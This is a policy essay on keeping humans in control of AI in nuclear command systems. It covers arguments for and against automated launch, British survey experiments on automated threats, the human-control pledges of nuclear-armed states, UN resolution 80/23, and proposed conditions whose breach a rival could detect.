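Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to automation than their title suggests. They described three other options: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and American missiles placed close enough to rivals to push them into negotiating. They wrote that their main concern was not which of these Washington chose. They also conceded that software cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a program learns the board game Go.

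O'Brien replied a month later that the threat was overstated. Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can hit ports but not inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but that has been true for decades.

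He also doubted that the machine would have accurate information. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would have fed false data to American sensors beforehand and might then start destroying them. He suggested keeping a president in command with mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the presidential aircraft, and submarines that carry sealed orders.

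O'Brien has the stronger argument for the United States, because his remedies deal with the death or isolation of the president, and the submarines deal with the loss of the silos. The conclusion may differ for other countries. A discussion on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* concluded that America does not need an automated chain of command but that Russia does. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, gives a possible reason: most of the American warheads that would survive a first strike were at sea, while the Russian military had shown no sign of moving towards a submarine-based force.

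### Testing an automated threat on British voters and MPs

Only experiments offer direct evidence on whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective, because no state is known to have openly made a nuclear threat backed by automation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments with British participants and published a revised account in *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin announces that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin keeps the decision to launch. In the other, AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence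 have confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system is switched on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of a mistaken launch if NATO stayed behind it. They also said whether they would support crossing the line. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Study | Participants | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing it | Chance of mistaken use if it does not |
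|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant | About 9 points lower | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

The second study was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs also read this milder wording, and each saw both versions in random order.

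The MPs' result is the most interesting because politicians are closer to the decision than voters. Automation barely changed their estimate of the danger, yet it made them less willing to defy Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or had a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The surveys tested neither explanation. The nine-point drop among 117 MPs is also a net shift of only about ten people.

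The public's answers fit Schelling's theory less well than they first appear to. On his reasoning, people should give in when obeying is safer than defying. In the first study, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Russia by 12.3 points but raised the perceived danger of obeying by slightly more, so it did not make obeying seem safer by comparison. The participants became more cautious anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents may itself push a target to back down, which makes sense if people believe that giving way would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

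Automating the threat did Russia little extra political harm in the first study. Participants who read about an automated threat were no more afraid of Russia in general, and no more supportive of military spending, than those who read about one that Putin controlled. Both groups were already alarmed, which left little room for a difference.

The experiments don't test a Soviet-style dead hand. In them, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, whereas *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the Soviet system, Perimeter, as fundamentally defensive. Participants were also told as a fact that the machine was on. A real government would have to convince its rival of that, and it is as hard to show that launch software is present as to show that it is absent. The experiments give some reason to think that automation would help a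 state that wanted to bully others, though the advantage looks small among politicians. Schwartz and Horowitz call the incentive "somewhat limited" and advise against building such systems.

### The case for saying nothing

Silence protects a state that has something to hide, such as ageing radars or software that does not work. It also leaves the state free to change its mind. A government can also use doubt deliberately, as the United States does with launch on warning. Podvig quotes a nuclear policy document saying that the United States does not rely on this option but that the ability to use it "complicates Russian assessments of war outcomes and enhances deterrence".

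Podvig also makes a case for restraint without a signal. He wanted Russia and the United States to keep all their forces at low readiness without revealing their alert status, because he thought visible, verified measures would probably make an accident more likely. If each side can watch the other's missiles, a precautionary order to raise readiness in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. A state could likewise keep AI out of its launch decisions without telling anyone. This would make it less likely to launch by mistake but would not reassure its rival.

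A state might hint that it has an automated launch system without confirming it. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Washington's ambiguity over Taiwan, and argue that the hint can have some effect if a rival merely thinks such a system might exist. However, their surveys suggest that vague warnings are less convincing. In the first study, 35 per cent of participants thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. MPs' estimates of the chance averaged about 34 per cent after the vague warning and 39 per cent after either explicit threat.

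Silence also becomes harder to keep up as other states find ways to prove their restraint. If 20 of 100 governments have automated their launch decisions and none of the rest can prove restraint, a rival should put the chance that a silent government has automated at 20 per cent. If half of the 80 restrained governments prove their restraint, 60 governments stay silent and the chance rises to 33 per cent. If nine in ten do, only 28 stay silent and it rises to 71 per cent. At present hardly any state can prove restraint in software, so silence reveals little. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia, unlike the other four recognised nuclear powers, has made no public commitment to human control. For now, that is weak evidence of what Russia has built.

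### Sending two messages at once

Most nuclear states want rivals to believe both that an attack would certainly bring retaliation and that no machine will start a war. Letting a computer launch weapons would make the threat of retaliation more credible, but it would destroy rivals' confidence that a machine won't start a war. Promising that a person will always decide may tempt an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing that person first.

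The two messages are compatible if the state does not need to act quickly. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the state does not have to rely on a computerized warning system. O'Brien suggests giving captains sealed orders to follow if the government is destroyed. British submarines already carry such orders, known as letters of last resort.

Delegation to people works in a similar way. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Suppose a leader has a 40 per cent chance of being able to order retaliation after a surprise attack. Before any attack, the state also delegates launch authority to three command posts, each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90 per cent chance that its officers will act. If these chances are independent, delegation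 raises the probability of retaliation from 40 to 90 per cent without any automated launch. A machine might raise it to 99 per cent, but that increase is unlikely to deter an attacker willing to accept a 90 per cent chance of retaliation.

The posts would have to be hidden or mobile, or one well-informed attack could destroy all three. Delegation also creates the risk that an officer with launch authority might use it without good cause. A state can limit this risk by releasing the authority only after a nuclear explosion on its territory and a loss of contact with its leaders, which were Perimeter's conditions. Russia has the people for such an arrangement. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes an underground rocket-force command bunker in constant contact with posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

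Threats to use nuclear weapons first are harder to reconcile with human control. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris. More submarines would not have settled his doubt, because it was about an American president's willingness to act. An automatic trigger would address that doubt. Giving up automatic triggers could therefore matter a good deal to a state that protects its allies with nuclear threats, but very little to one that threatens only to answer a nuclear attack on itself.

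### Which choice suits which state

Signaling restraint suits a state whose forces and command posts could survive a first strike, and whose rival is automating mainly out of fear. It also suits a state that worries more about a false alarm in the rival's system than about a deliberate attack. American forces and command posts could survive a first strike, and the country's rivals are quite possibly automating mainly out of fear, given their anxieties about American technology.

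A state has a serious case for automation only if a first strike could kill its leadership and destroy most of its weapons, and if it cannot afford submarines or does not trust its officers with delegated authority. Even then, it would have to show its rival that the system was on and would not fire by mistake. A government that could prove that much about its software could probably have proved restraint instead.

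Silence is reasonable for a state that has no convincing evidence to offer, or whose evidence would show an enemy where to strike. It is a poor choice for a state whose rival is already inclined to assume the worst, as India and Pakistan may each be about the other after their conflict in May 2025.

A government can also choose differently for different functions. It could pledge that only people will order a launch, publicise the arrangements that let officers retaliate if the capital is destroyed, and say nothing about the software in its radars. Rivals would still not know whether AI shapes the warnings shown to the person who gives the order.

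## What nuclear-armed states have declared so far

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. Their statements differ considerably, and the wording determines what a rival could later call a breach. The fullest collection of these texts is the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last revised in July 2026. An American commission on AI and national security proposed an early version of the idea in January 2021, when it recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons".

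### The wide promise and the narrow one

The United States, Britain and France made the widest promise in a working paper dated 29 July 2022, which they submitted to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning stage, where Petrov worked, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order. But "critical" is loose, since each government can decide for itself which actions count.

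In the same paper, the three governments also promised procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). That pledge does not mention AI, but a state that used software to shorten the time for a decision would have trouble keeping it.

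In October 2022 the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, promised "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This is stricter than the working paper's "involvement," which could mean watching an action, because a person in the loop has to approve it.

The statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 is much narrower, covering only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Suppose software alone classified a sensor reading as a missile and sent the alarm directly to a president. The president ordered a launch, and more software encoded the order and sent it to the crews. If those steps count as critical, the software's role would breach the 2022 working paper both before and after the president's decision. It would be consistent with the Lima statement,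 because a person made the decision. The two leaders also affirmed only "the need" for human control, which is weaker than a commitment to maintain it.

China agreed to the narrow wording. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before, and Biden's national security adviser called it an important first step. China's foreign ministry published nearly the same sentence, so each government can quote the other's words back to it. The agreement was weakened by its timing, because Biden had about two months left in office. Xi reached a further understanding with Biden's successor, Donald Trump, in November 2026.

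The Trump administration has kept the American promise but later changed its wording. On 31 October 2025, it joined Britain and France in repeating the 2022 wording in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations. In its May 2026 national report for the next NPT review, it promised that a person would "in all cases" stay in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

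The 2026 text drops the phrase "all actions critical to" from the earlier version. Read literally, the old text requires a person at every critical step before the president's decision, while under the new text, one officer checking the final briefing might be enough. The Arms Control Association treats the 2026 text as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one, but a foreign ministry would want to ask Washington whether the change was deliberate.

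### What the other governments have said

In June 2022, a month before the joint paper, Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so it leaves room for AI in those systems. The word "political" suggests that the person in control should be an elected leader, not just any human. France has relied on the joint paper and referred to it in its national report for the 2026 review.

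A Chinese white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, called for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control. This language is about weapons in general and would not restrict AI in early warning or in advice to commanders, two areas where Chinese official sources have said AI would be useful. A person can also take responsibility for what a machine has done without having controlled it. China's emphasis on responsibility goes back to at least 2021, when, as Su and colleagues note, it proposed that every state set up a mechanism to hold people accountable for military AI.

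Russia has been warier of terms such as "meaningful human control". In December 2024 it told the UN that human control was "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, but it opposed putting such terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. In its national report for the 2026 NPT review, Russia went further on nuclear weapons. It said it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (unofficial machine translation), with strict oversight by the country's highest political and military leaders.

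This partly supersedes Schwartz and Horowitz's observation that Russia was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to have made no public commitment to human control. The text is still modest, because Russia described its current practice without promising to continue it. Russia also did not explain who would exercise this oversight if its highest leaders were dead, the situation for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

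India's wording has become broader. In November 2025 its delegate told a UN committee that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include targeting and alert levels, though one phrase in a speech is weak evidence that the government meant to cover them. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the New Delhi think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, given firm political control of the weapons. It also argues that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while other states adopt AI, a pressure that could weaken India's commitment to human control.

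Pakistan warned in a submission to the UN that combining AI with nuclear forces could lead to miscalculation and accidents. It also noted that some states had committed to human control over nuclear use, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". This statement is not quite a promise to follow the principle. But Pakistan, unlike India, has also endorsed an international text that repeats the broad 2022 formula.

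Israel and North Korea have no entries in the Arms Control Association's collection. Both voted against the 2025 UN resolution on nuclear AI, and neither explained its vote, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), although both explained their votes on other nuclear drafts at the same session. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who controls them would come close to confirming that it has them.

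By contrast, North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers the system that commands those forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers acting on standing orders would launch the strike.

| State | Main wording | Does it reach beyond the launch decision? | Vote on UN resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
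| United States | Human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" decisions (October 2022, reworded May 2026) | Yes, to warning, advice and orders | Against |
| Britain | "Human political control" (June 2022); joint working paper (July 2022) | Yes, through the joint paper | Against |
| France | Joint working paper (July 2022) | Yes | Against |
| Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role" (2026) | Unclear | Against |
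| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024) and over "relevant weapons systems" (November 2025) | To weapons, but not to warning or advice | Abstained |
| India | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (February 2026) | Possibly | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle; endorsed the 2024 summit text | Yes, through the summit text | Abstained |
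| Israel | No known statement | – | Against |
| North Korea | No known statement on human control; 2022 law provides for an automatic strike | – | Against |

### The summits and the sentence that disappeared

The United States tried to persuade states beyond its two allies to adopt the wide formula. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which included the nuclear sentence from the working paper. The version launched internationally that November omitted that sentence and contained no nuclear commitment. Su and colleagues report that American officials had concluded from talks with allies that the nuclear question needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the revised declaration.

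The sentence reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the closing document of a summit in Seoul on responsible military use of AI. The blueprint described human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions as especially crucial. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China attended but did not sign. The hosts had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the blueprint is not legally binding and sets no penalty for violations.

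Two months after China refused, Xi agreed to the narrower sentence with Biden. China may have been willing to promise that a person would make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not to restrict the software that informs or executes that decision. It may also have disliked the first forum, where US allies were prominent. China gave no reason at the time, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

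Neither the United States nor China endorsed the closing document at the next summit in the series, held in Spain in February 2026. The United States restated its own nuclear promise three months later, so its reluctance seems to be about joining joint statements on AI rather than about human control of nuclear weapons.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the question to the UN General Assembly in 2025. It began consultations in July and presented a draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new mechanism and did not affect the budget (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The committee approved it on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

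The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

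The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands, in its first numbered paragraph, "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other governments, voluntarily and without harming their own security, how they will do this. The third calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reduce misreading between rivals.

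The resolution is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers whole systems, not only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is not clearly stricter than the American promise of a human in the loop. An officer who watched an automated warning system and could switch it off would be exercising oversight without approving anything. Software that recommended a strike when an officer asked for advice would not obviously be initiating a decision by itself. Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons and was vague about the follow-up, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

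The resolution uses the word "demands" but is not legally binding. Its most lasting effect may come from the fourth paragraph, which put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. By early December, no result from that session had received wide attention.

### Why states that accept human control did not vote for it

None of the nuclear-armed states that explained their votes defended leaving the decision to a machine. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated the three countries' promise of human control. India also thought that AI might improve nuclear command systems, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

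The complaint about balance is partly fair, because the resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it could reduce false alarms. Australia made much the same criticism but voted in favour, saying the text sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Other governments that wanted to support the resolution could have done the same.

Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate argued that nuclear AI belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, held mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. He also called the initiative premature, because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and any commitment would be open to conflicting interpretations. He has a point, since a government could technically comply with several existing promises while automating most of its warning system. But the resolution calls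 for the common understandings that Russia says are missing, and Russia's own report for the 2026 review relies on an undefined phrase, "a decisive role".

Pakistan objected that the resolution covered only command systems and left out other ways AI could affect nuclear risk, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. That omission could matter a good deal to Pakistan if India used AI to find Pakistani missiles or guide conventional strikes against them. Pakistan also said that the text did not account for how much states differ in the way they run their command systems and in what they disclose about them. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

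Both RSIS and ORF suspect that nuclear-armed states also wanted to avoid even non-binding expectations that might later constrain them. A separate Assembly vote supports this suspicion. It concerned the paragraph that merely put the subject on the next year's agenda, and 8 states voted against it while 44 abstained. That paragraph does not mention the benefits of AI, so a lack of balance cannot explain the opposition.

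The other evidence comes from a companion resolution on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Britain and France were not among the five states that voted against it. They seem to object to other countries making demands about their nuclear forces, while Washington also objects to UN rules on AI.

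A rival should therefore not treat a vote against resolution 80/23 as evidence that a state plans to automate. Supporting it would have exposed even a sincere government to yearly questions about secret systems. The votes do show that most nuclear powers are reluctant to take the next step of explaining publicly how they keep people in control, even though the resolution let them withhold anything that would harm their security.

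Mexico's compromises did not win over the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's original ambition to seek agreement, only for those states to "turn their back". Drafters of a successor might conclude that it is better to keep a stronger text, or to negotiate with one or two nuclear powers before presenting it.

### Does the principle legitimise nuclear use?

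A treaty or declaration that requires a human to decide on the use of nuclear weapons seems to imply that their use can be acceptable. This worries some states that want to abolish the weapons. In the 2025 debates, states raised this concern mainly about a different draft, a Japanese text on the road to disarmament. Equatorial Guinea's delegate said that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable. New Zealand disliked a reference to "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" because it implied that a responsible kind exists. The same objection would apply to the 2022 American, British and French working paper, *Principles and Responsible Practices for Nuclear Weapon States*.

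New Zealand nevertheless voted for resolution 80/23. Zimbabwe (2025) replied most directly to the objection, explaining that it supported the draft "not as a license for any use or threat of use" but as a demand that applies until states have eliminated the weapons. The drafters took the same precaution by including the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in each of the three paragraphs about human control and affirming in the preamble that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament.

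Forbidding one way of doing something does not permit all the others. In the case of the death penalty, a law that requires a judge to sign every death warrant presupposes executions, and an opponent of executions may resent that it makes them seem respectable. But the same opponent would hardly prefer a law that let a computer sign.

The reply is therefore logically sound, but the political worry is harder to dismiss. A government can point to its promise of human control as proof that it is a responsible nuclear power, and feel less pressure to disarm. Iran, which voted for the resolution, warned that risk reduction cannot replace disarmament. A nuclear-armed state could address much of this concern by adding to its declaration that the promise implies no right to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France already say that they share the ultimate goal of a world without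 nuclear weapons, so they should not find it hard to accept a reference to elimination.

### Choosing a forum

A government that declares its policy unilaterally can be as precise as it likes, because it does not have to negotiate the wording with other states. This allowed Britain to specify political control and the United States to cover ending a nuclear war as well as starting one. A government can also change a unilateral declaration without other states' agreement, as the United States did between 2022 and 2026.

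In a bilateral statement, a state makes the same commitment as the rival it most wants to reassure. If Beijing came to believe that Washington had broken the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, it could abandon its own commitment, which gives Washington some reason to comply. The statement does little for other states. India worries about China and Pakistan worries about India, but neither is a party to it.

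The five recognised nuclear powers have each made some statement on human control, but they have no joint text. They have agreed on joint wording before, in January 2022, when they affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. A five-power text on human control would commit Russia and China to the same wording as the three Western powers, and it would fit Russia's stated preference for talks among nuclear-armed states. Judging by the existing declarations, the sentence the United States and China agreed in Lima, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is about the most that all five could sign without conceding anything new. A promise that also covered warning and advice would be a real concession by Russia and China.

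There is little sign of such a negotiation. In July 2026, after that year's NPT review conference, the Arms Control Association still found "no agreed definitions, constraints, or guidelines" for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to put the principle into practice.

The UN offers the largest audience and a place on the agenda. With 118 governments on record, a state caught handing launch decisions to software would face more critics. Their involvement does not make detection more likely, because most of those governments know even less about the state's nuclear command system than its rivals do. The UN is also slow. Its talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer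 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A state can use more than one of these forums, and a state that opposed resolution 80/23 can still do what the resolution's second paragraph asks. It could write a precise national policy, send the text to its main rival with an invitation to match it, and then submit it to a wider body. The United States and Russia used their NPT national reports as that wider channel in 2026, and India, which is outside the treaty, used the Conference on Disarmament.

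This order works best for a broad promise, because neither Russia nor China has yet accepted one and waiting for them would mean making no promise at all. For a promise about the launch decision alone, a joint statement is more useful, since most nuclear powers have already made that promise individually. Either text would have to be specific enough for a rival to recognise a breach. No declaration so far lists which actions before the launch decision count as critical.

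## Turning human control into a promise that can be tested

Suppose a leader learns of incoming missiles and has four minutes to respond. Software has merged the sensor readings, rated an attack as 97 per cent likely and put three strike options on a screen, one marked as recommended. The leader approves the recommended option. The government has kept its promise that a human will decide, even though software supplied the evidence and the choices, and planners set the deadline to suit the software's speed.

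The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that it is unclear what meaningful control would be in such a case. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) told a Washington audience that his main message was that the worst risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from direct authority over weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. To do that, a government has to specify which functions its promise covers and choose conditions whose breach would leave evidence.

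### Control or judgment

American officials often prefer to speak of "human judgment". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Su and colleagues, officials avoid "in the loop" because it suggests that a person interacts with a weapon continuously until impact, which is close to impossible. The point is fair for intercontinental missiles, which nobody steers after launch. The United States nevertheless sets itself the stricter standard of a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

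Judgment is also harder to test than control. An officer who approves a recommendation after five seconds may or may not have thought about it, and the approval looks the same either way. Control at least involves actions, such as entering a code or switching a system off.

Changing the word would not satisfy Russia, because its 2024 objection to undefined terms also covered "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to the Arms Control Association. The objection may be partly tactical, but drafters can address it by leaving out the adjectives and describing what people and machines must do. They can draw on a UN report on autonomous weapons from the same year, which lists what states think an operator needs, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings and the power to limit its targets and interrupt it.

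Such a description would also still hold as the technology improves. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because nobody had fully studied the AI involved. That reason would no longer apply once someone had fully studied it.

### What to forbid, limit or allow

The table sorts six functions by how directly an error could lead to a launch and how easily a person could catch it first.

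| Function | What AI could do | Main danger | What to promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Merge satellite and radar data, discard false tracks, spot faulty sensors | It discards a real missile, or puts the same error into every channel | Limit: keep a warning source without AI |
| Attack assessment | Estimate whether a launch is part of an attack | It misses the political context, and officers defer to it | Limit: software advises, an officer decides what to report |
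| Option generation | Estimate damage, devise strikes, rank them | It narrows the leader's choices or favours a strike | Forbid ranking and recommending; allow damage estimates |
| Order transmission | Route messages around damage, detect intruders | It creates, alters or blocks an order | Allow routing; forbid creating or altering orders |
| Weapon guidance | Steer a weapon, or pick a new target in flight | The weapon hits something no person chose | Limit: steer only to the target a person chose |
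| Maintenance and logistics | Predict faults, schedule repairs | It misses a fault, or changes a launch setting | Allow, without access to launch settings or alert levels |

A ban on AI in sensor fusion would probably fail, because American early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. It would also give up benefits. Agahi notes, for example, that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles. This comparison is least reliable for a missile that nobody has seen fly before, which is one reason to keep another source of information. The boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons is also blurred. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is seeking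 AI to reduce confusion in missile defence, and information assembled for that purpose could also reach people who assess nuclear attacks.

Attack assessment depends more on context. Software may reliably detect a launch but fail to distinguish a test or an accident from the start of a war. Russia's nuclear doctrine, updated in November 2024, makes nuclear use depend partly on such assessments, including how critical a threat from conventional weapons has become. Software that made that assessment would help determine whether Russia had reached its threshold for nuclear use. Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as a warning from conventional war. The strike killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

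Experts disagree most about using AI to generate response options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) fears that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses that leave out creative solutions. Su and colleagues add that large language models can contribute to escalation, citing several studies and war games. But the New Paradigms Forum argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that a president with only minutes to decide cannot weigh options carefully today, so a tool that estimated each option's military effects and civilian deaths might lead to a more careful decision.

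Both arguments are plausible, but they are about partly different tools. Software can estimate how many people a pre-planned strike would kill without devising new strikes or marking one as best. A promise that allowed these estimates but forbade software from devising or ranking strikes would keep much of what the New Paradigms Forum wants. The state would give up options tailored to the moment, which no planner would have had time to check.

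The main protection when orders are transmitted is authentication, which is meant to ensure that forces act only on genuine orders. AI that reroutes a message doesn't threaten authentication if it cannot read or change the contents. Kimball raises a different danger, that a configuration error in software meant mainly for conventional forces could cause an accidental nuclear launch if conventional and nuclear systems share a network.

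Maintenance is the least disputed use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies potential gains in planning and predictive maintenance, and Shanahan thinks AI can help with warhead design, safety and security at minimal risk. He is much more worried about AI agents, which act across networks with little supervision, because enforcing limits on them is harder than giving them a task. A maintenance agent should therefore be able to read data from launch equipment but not write to it.

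AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* doubts that much of this matters. It argues that no leader wants to hand over the launch decision, least of all an authoritarian one. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. If this argument is right, a promise about the launch decision alone gives up nothing that any state wanted, and a rival learns more from promises about AI's role in warning and advice.

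### Six conditions a state could fail

Each condition below describes something that a state either does or does not do.

| Condition | Requirement | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Positive human act | An authorised person enters a command for every launch order | A log or test in which an order went out without one |
| No launch by default | Silence, a lost link or an expired timer never causes a launch | Code or wiring that connects such an event to a launch command |
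| Warning source without AI | At least one source uses its own sensors and no model trained on data | Two sources that share a model, or the closure of the older one |
| Minimum time to deliberate | A fixed number of minutes passes between the leader's briefing and any launch order | Exercise timings, or a contract specification, below the minimum |
| Power to reject advice | Officers can see the underlying data, overrule the software and switch it off | Drills in which officers almost never overrule planted errors |
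| Review before changes | An independent team tests each new version before use | A version in service that no review covers |

The state itself holds much of this evidence, and how inspectors might get access to it is a separate problem. But if a government accepted the conditions, both it and its officers would at least know what it had promised.

The US Congress used similar language for the human act in a 2024 law, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The word "positive" rules out software that proceeds unless somebody objects, so a human on the loop would not be enough. Under this principle and the ban on launch by default, the Soviet Perimeter system passes if the officers in the bunker could decline to launch, and fails otherwise.

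The third condition bans any model trained on data, which avoids an argument over whether older, rule-based software counts as AI. Whether the ban covers a piece of software depends on how engineers made it, a distinction that engineers on both sides would understand.

Requiring a minimum time for the leader's decision can restrict a state's whole nuclear posture. Suppose a state needs ten minutes to send a launch order and get its missiles clear. If an intercontinental missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the leader hears of it at minute 8, the leader has until minute 20 to decide. That leaves 12 minutes, so a five-minute minimum is easy to meet. If a submarine's missile takes 15 minutes and the leader hears of it at minute 4, the leader has until minute 5, which leaves only one minute. A state that kept its promise could not launch before that missile landed, and would have to rely on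 weapons able to survive the attack. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan would face this problem in almost every case. A minimum decision time is therefore a partial promise not to launch on warning, and a state should understand that before signing it.

Officers may be formally allowed to reject AI advice but never do so. Trainers could test this by planting false recommendations in drills. If officers overruled 45 of 50 in a year, their power to reject advice would be real, but if they overruled only three, it would be nominal. Trainers would have to mix in sound advice, or an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. People also cannot reject advice from a machine if they do not know a machine produced it. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

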